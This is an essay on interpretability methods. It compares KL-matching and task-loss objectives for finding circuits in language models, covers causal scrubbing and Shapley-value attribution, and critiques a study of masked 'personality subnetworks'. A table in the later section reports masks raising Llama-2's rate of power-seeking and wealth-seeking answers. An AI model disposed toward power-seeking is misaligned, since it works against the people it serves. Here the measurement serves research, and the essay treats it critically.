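On a prompt that the model gets wrong, a subnetwork can lower its KL by repeating the mistake and its task loss by correcting it. In the first section's example, a model asked to add 13 and 25 assigns a probability of 0.7 to 48 and 0.2 to the correct answer, 38.

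Minimising KL is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy with the model's probabilities as labels. The S³martCirc loss is therefore in effect a cross-entropy whose labels blend the model's distribution, weighted by α, with the correct answer, weighted by 1 − α. The output that minimises this loss is the blend itself.

| α | Best probability of 48 | Best probability of 38 | Other answers | KL from the model |
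|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.83 |

For any α strictly between 0 and 1, the best output differs from both the model's output and the correct one. Its top answer changes from 48 to 38 when α falls below two thirds.

The weight also determines which components the search keeps. Ablating the attention head in that example swaps the two probabilities, which raises KL by 0.63 and lowers cross-entropy by 1.25. At α = 0.75 the loss rises by 0.16, which favors keeping the head. At α = 0.25 the loss falls by 0.78, so the search removes it. Zheng and colleagues used both weights, so two of their circuits may handle the model's errors differently.

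A high α doesn't always protect components that lower the probability of the right answer. The search removes the head that keeps "Mary" down to 0.49 unless α is above about 0.89. Components with smaller effects need an even higher α, because KL shrinks with the square of the effect. In the two-weight model with B correct, if ablating a component moves the logit from 1 to 0.9, the ablation lowers the mixed loss at any α below 0.986. A loss that is mostly KL can therefore behave like a pure task objective for minor components.

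With the margin loss and equal weights, the total loss instead falls as the right answer's logit rises, until that answer leads by m, however confident the model was in its mistake. While the lead is below m, raising the logit by a small amount lowers the margin loss by the same amount. It raises KL by at most q(y) − p(y) times that amount, which is less because the difference between two probabilities is always below 1. KL therefore only affects which of the outputs that meet the margin has the lowest total loss. If outputs could be set freely, minimising this loss would correct every error, but a mask can't produce every possible output, so a real search may still leave some errors in place.

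When the model already leads by at least m, the margin loss is zero and the best output is the model's own. But with the S³martCirc loss at α = 0.75, the best probability for "Mary" is 0.62, higher than the model's 0.49.

### Constraints and separate scores

Using one objective as a constraint makes the compromise explicit. A researcher could minimise KL while requiring only that the task loss stay within a small tolerance of the original model's. Reproducing the original output meets that requirement even when the output is wrong, so nothing pushes the search to correct the model's mistakes. The constraint only rules out subnetworks that are much worse at the task.

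Another option is to reverse the constraint and minimise the task loss under a limit on KL. If KL on the addition prompt may not exceed 0.1, the probability of 38 can rise to at most 0.41, while 48 still has a probability of 0.52. The limit directly sets how far the subnetwork may depart from the model, whereas with α the permitted departure depends on how wrong the model was. A limit on average KL is looser, because the subnetwork can depart much further on a few prompts if it matches the model closely on the rest.

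*Multi-Granular Node Pruning* also describes a third version, in which the goal is to find the smallest circuit whose task loss is at most slightly above the model's. This is still a task objective, because the circuit can differ from the model in any way that keeps its task loss within that limit.

The benchmark with CPR and CMD reports the two scores separately, which avoids choosing a weight for the evaluation. At α = 2/3, an exact copy of the model and a subnetwork that corrects the answer by swapping the probabilities of 48 and 38 have the same mixed loss on the addition prompt, 0.54. But the copy has a KL of 0 and a cross-entropy of 1.61, while the corrected subnetwork has a KL of 0.63 and a cross-entropy of 0.36.

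Separate scores also let researchers label a component as harmful. A mixed search either keeps or deletes such a component, and readers can't tell why from the final mask. If ablating it raises KL and lowers cross-entropy, the model uses the component and does worse on that prompt because of it. Researchers still have to choose an objective for the search, but reporting both scores lets readers see how that choice affected the other score.

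## Which claims about mechanism or capability each objective supports

Suppose the model answers 48 to 13 + 25, and a search finds a subnetwork in it that answers 38. A researcher could draw at least four conclusions: that the model computes its answer with these weights, that the weights are enough for the task, that the model needs them for the task, and that the model could add correctly all along. The subnetwork's correct answer directly supports only the claim that the weights are enough, and only for this sum.

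| Claim | Objective that bears on it | What else to test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model computes its answer this way | Model-matching | Changes to values inside the full model | The full model responds differently from the circuit |
| These weights suffice for the task | Task | New prompts, other replacement values | The subnetwork fails on new prompts |
| The model needs these weights for the task | Task, with only these weights removed | Other replacement values, backup components | The rest of the model does the task as well without them |
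| The model has an ability it does not show | Task, but a good score is not enough | How much the mask itself contributes | The same search also finds abilities the model cannot have |

### What each claim requires

A claim about how the model computes its answer has to explain why it answers 48 instead of 38. The circuit needs a low KL divergence from the full model, but many circuits can match the same output, so the researcher also has to test the claim inside the full model. If the explanation is that one head wrongly signals a carry, the researcher can replace that head's activation with its activation from a sum where it signals no carry. The full model should then answer 38. If it still answers 48, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, perhaps because a second head sends the same signal.

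We can judge whether a subnetwork's weights are enough to solve the task without comparing its output to the original model's. The answer can depend on the values that replace the deleted parts, though. If a circuit works only when those parts are held at their averages, its weights are enough only in combination with those averages.

To find out whether the model needs the weights, a researcher removes only those weights and measures the rise in task loss. A large rise can be misleading because the replacement values may do damage of their own. For example, a value from another sentence can make later layers act as if the prompt contained different names. Li and Janson call this "spoofing" and distinguish it from the loss of information. They recommend using the least damaging constant as the replacement value. On name completion, this constant did 11% as much damage as zeros for the median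 component, 18% as much as values from random prompts, and 33% as much as averages. They measured damage by KL divergence, but misleading values can raise task loss too.

A model can use a component without needing it, so a small effect from removing the component doesn't show that the model doesn't use it. The intact GPT-2 Small uses its name mover heads, for example, but removing them hardly changes its preference for the right name because other heads compensate. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* offers statistical tests for criteria similar to the faithfulness, completeness and minimality that Wang and colleagues proposed for their name-completion circuit. None of these tests requires searching through other possible circuits.

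A hidden ability is hard to rule out, because another search might find it after one fails. It is also hard to confirm, because even when a search succeeds, the mask may have supplied something that the model lacked.

### The case for the task objective

Training adjusted the weights to lower the loss. If a component is there because it lowered the loss, the rise in loss after its removal is good evidence of what it is for, and its other effects on the output may be side effects, as the sound of a heartbeat is a side effect of pumping blood. The argument is strongest for loss on the whole training distribution, since a component can raise the loss on a narrow task and still exist because it lowers the loss elsewhere.

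People who compress or edit models also care mainly about how well the model does the task. Someone who wants to correct the model's sums needs to know that removing the carry head lowers the loss on 13 + 25. KL divergence shows only that removing it would change the output a lot.

*Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) applies the same idea to written explanations. A researcher lays out a hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. If one part checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, its value on an input starting with 5 should be interchangeable with its value on an input starting with 8. The method makes all such swaps throughout the network and replaces the values of parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with their values on random inputs. The score is 100% if the loss stays at the original model's level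 and 0% if it rises to the level that shuffled labels would produce.

Redwood Research tried this on a small model that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Explanations of two of its mechanisms scored 88% and 84% separately but only 72% together, so the combined account was partly wrong. For a model that continues repeated text, the first hypothesis scored 35%, and revisions raised the score to 86%.

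Causal scrubbing can use any average property of the output. Redwood Research usually chose the loss because they wanted to explain why a model achieves a low loss. In the discussion under *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, one reader asked why the method doesn't compare outputs directly. Someone argued in reply that the goal is sometimes to explain a single number, such as a model's good average score on test data. Knowing the reason for that score might help predict whether the model will do well on new data. An explanation that leaves out random interference between parts of the model gets a poor KL score, even though understanding the interference wouldn't help with that prediction.

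*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* also gives examples in which an average loss hides a false explanation. In one, the correct output is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1, but the model just returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. To test the false hypothesis that the model returns the second bit, causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, which changes the model's output half the time. The model is still right half the time, so the hypothesis scores 100%.

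The same thing can happen when a model does better than chance. Another model in the post adds up a list of numbers, but its total is always 2 too high. The last number is always 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that this number doesn't matter. Swapping it at random reduces the error to 0 a quarter of the time, increases it to 4 a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves it at 2. The average error is still 2, so this hypothesis also scores 100%. Comparing outputs, or comparing losses one input at a time, would expose both mistakes. According to the post, such cancellation is more likely when the model performs badly, which is also when the two objectives differ most.

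Redwood Research acknowledges a related problem with heads that lower the right answer's score. An explanation that leaves out these heads can look complete because the test removes their harmful effect. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add to the explanation whatever details change the result most.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later took the argument for results further. He doubts that researchers will find very faithful explanations of realistic models and recommends judging work on model internals by how much it helps with practical tasks.

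### The case for matching the model

The weights that produce a model's correct answers also produce its mistakes, and an explanation of the model has to cover both. Someone who knows only how the model adds correctly would not expect a wrong answer such as 48.

This matters most to an auditor, who has to find out what a system does before people rely on it. Suppose a company uses the model to add up bills, and one component makes some totals too high and corrects others. The component may have no effect on the average loss, so someone explaining only that average could dismiss it as noise, even though it causes some customers to be overcharged.

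The auditor could treat 48 as the label and search for the components that make it likely, but only after discovering the error. Using KL divergence doesn't require knowing the errors in advance, although the text must still include prompts that cause them.

Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid. They suggest using CPR, their score for performance, to find components that encourage a behaviour. They suggest using CMD, their score for distance from the model, to explain the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including an unwanted one.

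### True to the model or true to the data

A similar dispute arose earlier over how to measure the importance of a model's inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, studied Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. The method adds the features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. At each step, it must fill in the missing features. The "interventional" version fills them in without regard to the known features, while the "observational" version infers them from the known features.

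Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and spending always equals income in the data. If an applicant's income raises the prediction by 3, the interventional version gives income a score of 3 and spending a score of 0. The observational version gives each a score of 1.5, because either one is enough to infer the model's prediction.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. For example, an applicant refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responded to. In a test on real loan data, the researchers ranked each applicant's features by score and changed the top ones to average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional scores.

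A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about any particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that used few genes. Observational scores found more of the 40 because they also assigned importance to genes correlated with those the model used. But the researchers could get about the same benefit from interventional scores by instead fitting a model that spreads weight over correlated genes. This took seconds, whereas estimating the quantities needed for the observational scores took six hours.

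The argument about purpose also applies to circuits. The applicant is like the auditor, while the biologist, like a user of the task objective, is interested in something other than the model's own output. But the parallel is limited because both versions of the Shapley value explain the model's output and differ only in how they remove features. That difference is closer to the choice between zeros and values from another prompt than to the choice between KL and cross-entropy.

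*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three independent choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. Choosing between KL and cross-entropy is part of the second choice. Some of the 26 methods measure loss against true labels, and others measure loss against the model's own output. Two methods that both remove features one at a time can explain different things, because one measures the prediction and the other measures the loss on labels.

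Researchers still disagree over Shapley values, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice a source of controversy. For circuits, the objective and the ablation method are separate choices, so a paper that names only one leaves the other unspecified.

### One operation, two measures

Compression and explanation can use the same operation. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces a hidden unit with a constant or a weighted sum of the remaining units. The next layer can absorb the replacement into its weights, which leaves a smaller network. This network can serve as a compressed model or a simplified explanation of the original, but the two uses need different tests.

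A compressed model has to perform well, but Asiaee tests an explanation by copying the values of some remaining units from a run on another input into both the original and smaller networks, then checking whether the two still choose the same answer. This is a stricter form of matching because the smaller network has to respond like the original to internal changes as well as to ordinary inputs.

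Asiaee uses the same kind of expansion as in the third section to estimate the effect of a replacement. The expansion's gradient term remains when the effect is measured by task loss, but disappears when it is measured by squared distance from the original logits, as it does for KL.

Accuracy after further training was a poor guide to which units mattered. Asiaee removed up to three quarters of the units in one block of an image classifier and then trained the rest further. Accuracy ended within 0.7 points of the original 84.6% with each of six ways of choosing the units. The highest accuracy, 85.3%, came from choosing at random.

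The test with copied values distinguished well-chosen units from random ones in a smaller classifier, without further training. When Asiaee kept three quarters of the units in one layer, the reduced network agreed with the original 86% of the time if he chose the units by their effect on the logits, and 72% of the time if he chose them at random. The experiments used different networks, and the block in the first had so many spare units that removing units at random barely lowered accuracy even before further training. Still, the first experiment shows that a pruned network's good performance doesn't necessarily show which units the original relied on.

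Asiaee also tested whether each method still chooses the same units after the rescaling described in the third section, which changes the size of the weights but not the network's outputs. After many random rescalings, a method that ranks units by how much their activity varies chose a set that overlapped with its original choice no more than a random set would. A score that also takes the outgoing weights into account chose the same units every time. A method that fails this test is a poor basis for a mechanism claim, because it can select different units for the same computation.

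### From a better subnetwork to a hidden ability

When a subnetwork does better than the whole model on new prompts, some mask has turned the model's weights into a network that can do the task. Masks can do this even when the weights are random. To claim that the model could already do the task, a researcher also has to show that the ability came from the weights and not the mask.

The number of choices a mask involves helps show whether an ability was already in the model's weights. Suppose that removing one of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads raised its accuracy on new two-digit sums from almost zero to 80%. Choosing one head out of 144 takes about 7 bits of information, far too little to specify the answers to thousands of sums, so the ability to add must have been in the weights. A mask with a separate choice for each of 124 million weights can hold far more information, so the same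 result would not be enough to show this.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, use masks over individual weights. They argue that language models already contain different personalities, and that a mask can bring one out without any training. Their stated goal is to maximise the probability of answers that fit the personality, which is a task objective. But their method doesn't compute this probability when it builds the mask. It runs the model on about a hundred sample texts for the personality and scores each weight by

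score = |w| · average size of the weight's input

It then keeps the highest-scoring weights into each unit, for example the top 40%. A second version also uses curvature. Each version has a contrastive form that favours weights whose inputs differ between opposite personalities.

One test measured how often a model gave the answer that fitted a particular behaviour. The results for Llama-2 13B were as follows.

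| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Identifying hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt describing the behaviour | 41.0% | 44.0% | 58.5% |
| Adding retrieved examples to the prompt | 45.5% | 50.5% | 64.5% |
| Mask | 51.5% | 54.5% | 89.0% |
| Contrastive mask | 54.0% | 66.0% | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 71.0% | 97.5% |

Each question has two answers, only one of which fits the behaviour, so guessing would presumably score 50%. The scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 questions and a standard error of about 3.5 points. If so, the power-seeking results for these masks are hard to distinguish from guessing, but the contrastive mask clearly affected the other two behaviours. The size of that effect is unknown because Ye and colleagues do not report the unmasked model's score without a prompt.

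Their claim gets more support from a questionnaire based on the Myers–Briggs types, which describe a personality with four letters. INFP and INTP differ only in whether someone prefers feeling (F) or thinking (T). The unmasked model scored 1 point towards feeling. The INFP mask raised this to 7 points, and the INTP mask changed it to 7 points towards thinking. General damage from pruning would not explain why two such similar masks had opposite effects.

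The method also has less freedom than a trained mask because it never adjusts the mask to improve the answers, and the sample texts affect the scores only through average activity. The score passes Asiaee's rescaling test, since doubling a weight's input and halving the weight leaves their product unchanged.

The masks also did little harm to the model's other abilities. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3 8B's accuracy fell from 37.8% to between 36.2% and 36.9%. A low KL divergence on unrelated text would be stronger evidence that the rest of its behaviour stayed the same.

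However, the name "personality subnetworks" may be misleading. The masks for opposite ends of a personality dimension differed by only about 1% on average, so they seem to be small variations on one large subnetwork.

Ye and colleagues also tried to show that their subnetworks reveal how the model itself computes. Llama-3 8B normally tests as ENFJ, where J stands for judging. With the INFP mask, it scored 15 to 4 in favour of perceiving (P). When they restored the deleted weights in one early MLP matrix, the score changed to 13 to 6 in favour of judging. They conclude that these weights were necessary for encoding INFP.

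But the restored weights are the ones the mask had removed. The test shows that deleting them was necessary for the mask's effect, not that the remaining weights compute an INFP personality in the intact model. In the earlier example of two components that cancel each other, restoring the deleted component also removes the subnetwork's pronoun rule, even though the full model's output never followed that rule.

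Ye and colleagues compared their masks with prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning, which shows how well masks change behaviour. Testing whether the masks reveal personalities or create them would require different controls. The simplest would be a mask of the same size that keeps randomly chosen weights, or one built from neutral text such as encyclopedia articles. Deleting more than half of the weights might shift a questionnaire score by itself, and these controls would measure that shift.

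A network with random weights would be too weak a control here. It would produce gibberish under any mask of this kind, which would show only that training matters. A model trained on text without the personality in question would be a more informative control. If a mask still brought out the personality in that model, the original result would be little evidence of what the first model had learned.

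Researchers could run a nonsense-label control by inventing a personality with arbitrary traits, such as one that likes parties in questions about summer and hates them in questions about winter. A method that produced this personality as easily as a real one could probably produce almost anything. A method based on average activity may be too crude to produce it, in which case the control would strengthen Ye and colleagues' claim.

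The test prompts should also differ in kind from the sample texts. When prompted for its personality type, one masked model outputs "INFP" and a description of that type. This output could come from the vocabulary of the sample texts. Prompts that call for choices in stories or negotiations, without mentioning personality, would be a better test.

Mask size also matters. Ye and colleagues tried removing between 20% and 80% of the weights. One version of their method produced the intended personality type most often when it removed 40% (a 69% success rate), and the other when it removed 60% (a 75% success rate). A stronger test would be to restore all the weights that the masks for two opposite types both delete, and remove only the 1% or so on which they differ. If the personality still appeared, the case for a hidden ability would be much stronger, because a far smaller change to the model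 would have produced it.

Prompting gives more direct evidence because it leaves the weights unchanged. In Ye and colleagues' examples, the unmasked model can answer as Dr Watson when prompted to. It therefore has some ability to play a character, and the mask may only make it do so more strongly or without being asked. If a model got two-digit sums wrong under every prompt, a mask might be the only evidence of a hidden ability, and the claim that the model has that ability would depend much more on these controls.
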